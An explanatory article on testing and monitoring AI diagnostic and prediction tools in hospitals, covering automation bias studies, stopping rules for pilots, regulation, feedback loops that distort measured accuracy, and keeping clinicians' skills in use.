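Doctors sometimes have no natural moment to record a first judgement before seeing an AI's suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model from written cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. These included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment.

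The assistant also ran during the other 120 consultations, with its output hidden, so the researchers knew when its main suggestion would have been wrong.

| Main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when visible | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The assistant can't be blamed for all 29 wrong diagnoses in the first row, because doctors whose suggestions were hidden often made the same mistakes. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so chance could explain it. Seeing the advice seems to have moved doctors towards it about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

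The researchers could not calculate relative AI reliance or self-reliance because the doctors recorded no first diagnosis. Pausing each consultation halfway to ask for one would have changed the conversation under study.

Consultations took 35 seconds longer on average with the assistant, an increase of 11%. The assistant helped mostly in the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter of cases the doctors did about 8 points worse with it. This pattern is probably exaggerated, because the researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had got it wrong. Some cases would have counted as hard only because a few doctors happened to get them wrong.

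The doctors rated the assistant's usefulness 4.4 out of 5, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed both the possible over-reliance and the poorer results on easy cases. The doctors had no reference material in either condition, so the study may overstate how much the assistant would help in a real clinic. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

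### Explanations

If a simulation shows that doctors follow wrong advice, the hospital or the manufacturer can change how the tool presents it. One option is to show the reasons for the advice, so that users can spot bad ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI's prediction. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

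| Advice | Change from unassisted accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from biased advice by only about two points, which could be due to chance. A clinician has to know a lot about both X-rays and AI to infer from a highlighted patch that a model is relying on the patient's age. Highlighted areas may also add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

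These results concern explanations that show which part of an image a prediction came from. Explanations that users can check against independent evidence, such as a laboratory value in the patient's record, might work better because they are easier to check.

### Requiring a first judgement

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI suggestion with an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting, or clicking to request it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, but did not eliminate it.

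Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. The low ratings are a problem for a hospital because users tend to bypass steps they dislike. A doctor can type "no fracture" for every patient just to see the software's result. However, none of the participants was doing professional work, and doctors who usually form their own view first may object less.

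*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work among 70 American physicians using a specially configured version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of each written case before answering. The other answered first, using conventional resources, then gave the AI their answer and could revise it after seeing its analysis. The AI also compared its analysis with the physician's and pointed out disagreements.

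| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, conventional resources | 75% | |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |

The group that saw the AI first did slightly better overall, although it should have done worse if early advice leads people astray. Chance could explain both this difference and the difference in time. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1 to 16). But the AI alone scored about as well as the assisted physicians, so giving its advice more influence would tend to raise scores. The result could reverse with a less accurate tool, which the trial did not test because it had no seeded errors.

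Physicians who answer first can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, researchers told the model to disregard the physician's answer and produce an independent list of diagnoses. The list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had received them beforehand, compared with 3% when it had not. A second opinion that repeats the first can falsely reassure the physician. The remedy is to record the physician's judgement but withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own.

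Nearly all the physicians in both groups enjoyed using the system, so requiring users to make their own judgement first doesn't have to make a tool unpopular. But these physicians had volunteered for an AI study and were paid for their time. Six of the 43 who were supposed to answer first did not follow the procedure in every case, even with a researcher available to help.

The wider evidence on order is also mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who considered one after the other. That comparison covers many kinds of task and sequence, so a hospital would do better to test both orders with its own tool, including on cases that the tool gets wrong.

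### Practice with mistakes

Training is cheaper than redesigning a tool, but telling people about automation bias may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

Letting people experience a tool's failures during training may work better than only warning them that it can fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail occasionally during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. This fits the idea that complacency is learned carelessness.

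People who check more may still miss errors, and the experiment was too small to show how long the effect lasts. Seeing failures could also make users reject good advice. A hospital can use its seeded-error test as training and repeat it months later with new cases. It should check that self-reliance has risen and that the share of mistakes doctors correct after good advice has not fallen.

### A supervised pilot and rules for stopping

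In a simulation, testers control when the advice arrives. In a pilot, the hospital may discover that the software's result appears after the patient has gone home, or that doctors open the marked copy of the X-ray before the original. Nurses may also have to make unplanned phone calls, as happened with Duke's sepsis tool. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a person approve each output during a pilot, and that staff have a tested way to continue without the tool.

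In a pilot, six doctors might use the fracture software for a month while a specialist reviews every disagreement on the same day. The pilot can't establish that the software is safe, because even if none of 300 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 100.

The hospital should decide in advance which results would stop the rollout. By the time the pilot ends, it will have paid for the software and trained its staff, and managers may be tempted to explain away a bad result. The limits in this table are invented.

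| Step | Result that would stop the rollout |
|---|---|
| Silent trial | The software finds fewer than 80% of fractures or marks more than 10% of healthy wrists |
| Simulation | Doctors do no better with the software than without it, or keep fewer than half of their correct judgements when it is wrong |
| Pilot | More than one result in 20 arrives after the doctor has decided, or the specialist finds a serious injury that a doctor dismissed because of the software |

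The doctors in the 200-case example would pass the simulation because they kept 55% of their correct judgements, but the confidence interval around that figure extends well below 50%. To be confident that the true rate was above 50%, the hospital would need nearly 400 cases in which a doctor was right and the software wrong. It therefore has to decide beforehand whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the lower end of the confidence interval, and set the number of cases accordingly.

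### Rules and guidelines

Most AI devices reach hospitals without public evidence of this kind. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Some manufacturers may have run tests without registering them, but hospitals can't easily learn from those.

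Researchers who test a tool with its users can follow DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of decision support. It recommends that they describe the setting, the users and how the tool fits into the work. They should also report how users learned to use the tool, how often they departed from its advice and why, and any errors or safety problems. DECIDE-AI does not set a standard that the tool must meet, so a study can follow the guideline in full and still show that the tool is dangerous.

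The FDA's January 2026 guidance recommends that manufacturers explain in plain language what their software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. These explanations are meant to meet the FDA's condition that clinicians be able to review the basis of a tool's advice. The guidance doesn't require evidence that clinicians do check the advice, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows how large the difference can be between being able to check it and doing so.

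Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph could still make the same mistake, as the line-up in the Robert Williams case showed.

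These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 does not specify how a provider should show that overseers are aware of automation bias. A seeded-error test would be stronger evidence of this than a warning in the manual.

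The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, covering AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team. EASA divides teaming into cooperation, in which the system carries out tasks allocated in advance, and collaboration, in which person and system pursue a shared goal and can reallocate tasks as the situation changes. Collaboration requires both to keep track of the same situation, so a simulator test of a collaborative system would have to include sudden changes in who does what. A crew can perform well while tasks stay fixed and still lose track of the situation when the automation returns a task to them, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

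## Monitoring after deployment

Clinicians who act on a tool's warnings can make the tool look less accurate, because they prevent some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. If clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those patients from deteriorating, the tool's recorded positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%, although the software hasn't changed.

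The records would look the same if the tool had become less accurate, so that only 20 of the flagged patients were ever in danger and treatment saved nobody. The hospital should question the tool if that happened and keep it if treatment did save patients, but managers can't tell which happened from the predictive value alone.

Retraining the model on these records can undo the benefit. Suppose the 100 patients all had low blood pressure and a fast pulse, and the tool raises an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%. Early treatment lowered their rate of deterioration to 20%, so the retrained model predicts a 20% risk for such patients and stops flagging them. Staff no longer treat them early, and the rate returns to 40 in every 100. Retraining on those new records would bring the alerts back.

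Treatment can distort a model even before anyone uses it. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. Doctors who used the score to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept such patients alive.

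Giving the model information about treatment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A New Zealand heart-risk model includes whether a patient takes drugs for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the drugs, it predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a doctor changes the entry to "no drugs", the prediction drops to 11%. The drugs are unlikely to cause the extra risk, since doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk. van Geloven and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. That requires either large randomised trials or records that contain all the important reasons for treatment.

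### Forecasts that confirm themselves

A forecast can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

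The numbers below are invented, and the AUC measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died.

| | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model guides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's measured accuracy improves. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would report a success.

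Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on how the hospital treated patients before it had the model and how it uses the score now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a simple case in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
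|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

An alert that prompts new treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the last row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, because doctors were already treating some patients and not others. The researchers suggest using the table to look for harm from a model that a hospital has already introduced without proper testing, and they don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

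Stable calibration can be just as misleading. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% risk go on to have the outcome. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that stays well calibrated after it is introduced has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients for whom the change made no difference.

### Retraining and interacting models

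Feedback can also pass from one model to another. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked.

| Simulated use | Effect |
|---|---|
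| Retrain a model that predicts death, after clinicians have used it | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% at a sensitivity of 90% |
| Build a model that predicts death, after clinicians have used one that predicts kidney injury | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% at a sensitivity of 90% |
| Use both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, clinicians who prevent kidney injury also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed it, so the records understate how dangerous the original signs were. When clinicians use both models at once, acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and makes the other prediction out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that staff would need to gather fresh data before relying on the second prediction, and that doing so can be expensive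 or impractical.

The ranges are wide because hospitals seldom know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much good it will do. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from intensive care data, so the percentages may not apply to image software or language models. Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model, so that developers know whose outcomes it might have changed. But developers can't just delete those patients from the training data, because the patients who remain would differ from the ones the model is meant for.

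*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found that regular retraining improved a model that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted. Over six simulated years, the model's average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months was no better. The simulation had no feedback loop, because the predictions couldn't change whom doctors admitted. Retraining seems useful for keeping up with outside changes, such as a pandemic, but risky when the model's own advice has changed the outcomes.

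### Separating the tool's effect from other changes

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that gives the tool to randomly chosen clinicians the best way to find out what it does. Hospitals rarely study a tool at all once they have adopted it. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only two of 20 studies evaluated a tool after deployment, and one of those relied on interviews with 16 clinicians. A hospital that has already decided to introduce a tool still has several ways to measure its effect.

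In a staggered introduction, the hospital draws lots to decide which wards start first. If three wards have the tool in June and three don't, a heatwave or a new antibiotic policy affects both groups. The comparison assumes that the wards would otherwise have changed in similar ways, and that the tool has little effect on wards still waiting for it. The launch is slower, and the hospital has to collect data on wards that don't yet have the software. Few hospitals can train everyone at once, so some wards have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them, though staff on those wards may object that their patients are missing a useful tool. The comparison ends when the last ward starts, so this design is poor at detecting the loss of skills over years.

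Switching the tool off on randomly chosen days lets a hospital keep comparing performance with and without it indefinitely. The comparison assumes that staff don't postpone difficult cases until the tool is back, so they shouldn't know the schedule in advance. As with the colonoscopy trials, the hospital also needs a baseline from before the launch, because unassisted performance may have declined since. Alternating between two ways of working disrupts staff, and one objection is that patients who come on days without the tool get worse care.

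A hospital can estimate that harm. If a fracture tool prevents two missed fractures per 1,000 patients, a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a year and switches the tool off on one day in 20 will treat about 500 patients without it and miss one extra fracture a year. In return, the hospital learns whether the tool still works, and its doctors practise working without it in case it fails. This argument is convincing for a wrist fracture that a specialist will catch later, but much less so for a missed cancer.

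A hospital can also have doctors read a sample of cases without the software's help. For a random 5% of X-rays, the software could hide its result until the doctor has recorded a reading, then show it before the patient goes home. This takes a few minutes of the doctor's time and the patient loses almost nothing, so the ethical objection is weak. The method assumes that doctors read these X-rays as carefully as they would if no help were coming.

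Alerts are harder to test this way, because a late alert may be useless. In the opening example, alerts saved one in five flagged patients, so hiding the alerts for five such patients would on average let one deteriorate. A hospital that knew this couldn't justify hiding them, but hospitals usually don't know how many patients their alerts save. In that case, a hospital could hide alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where staff are least sure that an alert helps. Or it could show every alert and compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as ill but got no alert.

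An interrupted time series needs no one to go without the tool. Researchers plot a result every month for a year or more before and after the launch, and fit the line

rate in month *t* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃*D*(*t* − *T*),

where *T* is the month of the launch and *D* is 0 before it and 1 from then on. β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is any sudden change at the launch, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards.

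Suppose a detection rate rises steadily from 26.0% to 28.2% in the 12 months before a tool's launch and averages 27.5% in the 12 months after it. Compared with the pre-launch average of 27.1%, this is a small gain. But if the earlier trend had continued, the second year would have averaged 29.5%, so detection is two percentage points lower than expected.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the launch. The Pittsburgh children's hospital changed five things at once, so it would not have met the second assumption. The main practical burden is collecting good records long before the launch. The ethical problem is that every patient is exposed if the tool does harm, so a hospital should check the results as they come in and decide beforehand what would make it stop using the tool.

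Results from all these designs are harder to interpret if the software changes during the study. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a model may be out of date by the end of a trial lasting a year or more. Definitions also change. New international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A hospital can ask the supplier to postpone updates during a study, or at least record which version produced each piece of advice.

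### What one hospital can detect

The number of cases a study needs depends mostly on the size of the change. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. In each period, it needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases, where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. For a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, as at the Polish centres, this gives 822 colonoscopies per period, and a slightly more exact formula gives 825.

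| Change | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% | about 825 |
| Detection rate falls from 28.4% to 25.4% | about 3,430 |
| Serious missed injuries rise from 2 to 4 per 1,000 patients | about 11,700 |

The four Polish centres together performed 795 colonoscopies in the three months before they introduced their tool, or about 200 each. For a comparison of similar size, one such centre would need about a year of records from before the launch and another year from after it. By then, some of its doctors may have left, and it may have bought new equipment.

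The table also treats every colonoscopy as independent, although results from the same doctor tend to be alike. Suppose a hospital compares doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, each doctor performs 43 colonoscopies, and the intracluster correlation is 0.02. The design effect is then 1.84, which raises the requirement for each group from 825 colonoscopies to about 1,520, performed by 35 doctors. With only 19 doctors per group, each would have to perform about 320, because extra colonoscopies by the same doctors add little new information. Comparing the same doctors before and after the launch requires fewer cases, since lasting differences between doctors cancel out.

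A single hospital can detect a large change in something common, such as how often doctors find adenomas or how long they take to read an X-ray. It will probably miss a doubling of a rare harm unless it pools its records with other hospitals. It also can't learn much about any one doctor. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients could have a true rate from about 19% to 37%, so the hospital couldn't distinguish a six-point loss of skill from chance.

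Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that tests each month's results separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. A cumulative sum, like the one in the Japanese colonoscopy study, avoids this if the hospital sets the limits for the running total to account for repeated checks.

### Signals to track

Because health outcomes change slowly and for many reasons, a hospital also needs to watch how its staff use the tool.

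| Signal | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override quality | Experts judge a random sample of overrides and acceptances for each type of alert | Experts may anchor on the tool's advice |
| Time spent | The system logs reading time, especially for cases the tool leaves unmarked | Faster reading may be more efficient rather than less careful |
| Omission errors | A specialist without the tool rereads random unmarked cases | A small sample may contain no errors |
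| Unassisted skill | Doctors read test cases, or a random share of real ones, without the tool | Doctors may try harder on a test |
| Trainees' progress | Teachers compare unassisted scores with those of earlier trainees at the same stage | The trainees or the teaching may have changed |

Omission errors need a deliberate search because nobody gets a warning about them. If 1% of unmarked X-rays contain a missed fracture, a specialist who rereads 300 of them will find about three. That is too few to measure a trend, but these cases can show which kinds of fracture the software misses.

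Some design changes make it easier to record when users check an AI tool's output. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the New York hospital group linked every fact in its AI-written summaries to the original clinical note. A hospital with such links could count how often doctors open them and see whether they open them less often as they get used to the tool.

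The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance that hospitals should monitor quality continuously and report AI-related adverse events to their governing boards, as summarised in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The amount of monitoring should depend on the setting and how directly a tool affects decisions about patients, according to Jimerson Firm's *Healthcare AI Regulation 2025* (2026). But Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that most organisations have no way to monitor their models continuously.

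### Reporting incidents

A useful incident report records what the tool displayed, which version was running, when the user saw the advice and what they decided. Staff should save these details immediately, because an update can make the advice impossible to reproduce. They should also report near misses, such as when a doctor rejects a dangerous dose recommended by the tool, because the same fault could harm another patient.

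Staff may not report problems if they fear that a report will be used as evidence against them, a fear shared by some of the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation that reduces this fear. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. A hospital can separate safety reports from discipline, though it can't promise immunity from a lawsuit.

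In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them, report serious incidents, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The postponed dates for high-risk systems also apply to these duties. Makers of medical devices already have to monitor their products under separate EU rules.

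A provider could collect a lot of data on accuracy without learning whether users have lost skills or patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly criticise the monitoring that American and European medicines regulators recommend, which seems to focus on how well models predict. Hospitals in the United States may also receive less information before they buy, because the government has proposed dropping rules that require developers to test new AI products on users and make the products' decisions transparent to clinicians. AONL's *AHA, clinicians worry about administration plans to relax AI safeguards* reports objections from the American Hospital Association.

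### Keeping skills in use

In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in routine service when conditions are suitable, such as when workload is low, and to emphasise it in training. The European regulator EASA gave similar advice that year. Manual flying practice may not be enough by itself. Results from Casner and colleagues suggest that simulator sessions should also make pilots work out what has gone wrong.

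Hospitals have begun to set their own rules. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, another American hospital system, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees. These rules may prevent never-skilling, but they do less about deskilling, because a doctor who could read an X-ray unaided three years ago may not read one as well today. Checking unaided skills again each year would help, and so would the days with the tool switched off. A doctor who reads 2,000 X-rays a year would read about 100 unaided if the hospital hid the software's results on one day in 20, though nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

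Hospitals can't preserve every old skill, so they have to choose which to keep. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. The strongest candidates are the skills clinicians need to work during a system failure and to notice the tool's mistakes.

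Some people doubt that the effort will be worthwhile for long. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians with AI at the thinking parts of medicine. Two of its writers, Neal and Vinod Khosla, run a health AI company and a venture capital firm. Even if the viewpoint is right, hospitals that still ask a doctor to approve each decision need doctors who can tell when to refuse.

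### When to withdraw a tool

A hospital should suspend a tool immediately if it attaches results to the wrong patients, loses an important source of data or floods staff with false alarms, as happened in Michigan early in the pandemic. Suspending the tool is easier if staff have practised working without it. The hospital can switch the tool back on after finding the cause and testing the repair with the tool's output hidden from staff.

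Permanently withdrawing a tool is justified if a fair comparison shows that patients do worse with it, or that they do no better and staff save no time. Low accuracy is a reason to investigate, but withdrawal also requires evidence about outcomes, because successful treatment can lower a tool's measured accuracy. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the Epic Sepsis Model's poor results in Michigan.

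The Michigan figures can be used to estimate roughly how much feedback could have lowered the model's measured sensitivity, which was 33%. The model flagged 6,128 patients who did not develop sepsis. If its alerts had prevented sepsis in 866 of them, its true sensitivity would have been 50%. For a true sensitivity of 80%, the alerts would have had to prevent sepsis in about 6,000, or nearly all of them. Feedback might therefore explain some of the model's low sensitivity, but it is implausible that the model was good and only looked poor because of feedback.

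When a tool's measured accuracy drops, the hospital can first check whether its data or patients have changed. It can then check whether staff are treating flagged patients earlier than before, and whether fewer patients are deteriorating overall. If treatment hasn't changed, the tool's effect on treatment can't explain the drop, and the tool has probably become less accurate.

Switching a tool off doesn't necessarily restore doctors' earlier performance. At the Polish centres, detection was lowest on the days when doctors worked without the tool after it had been introduced. If the tool caused the decline, removing it might at first have lowered detection further. A hospital in that position could have doctors practise on recorded cases and gradually increase the number of days without the tool, while measuring whether unassisted detection recovers.
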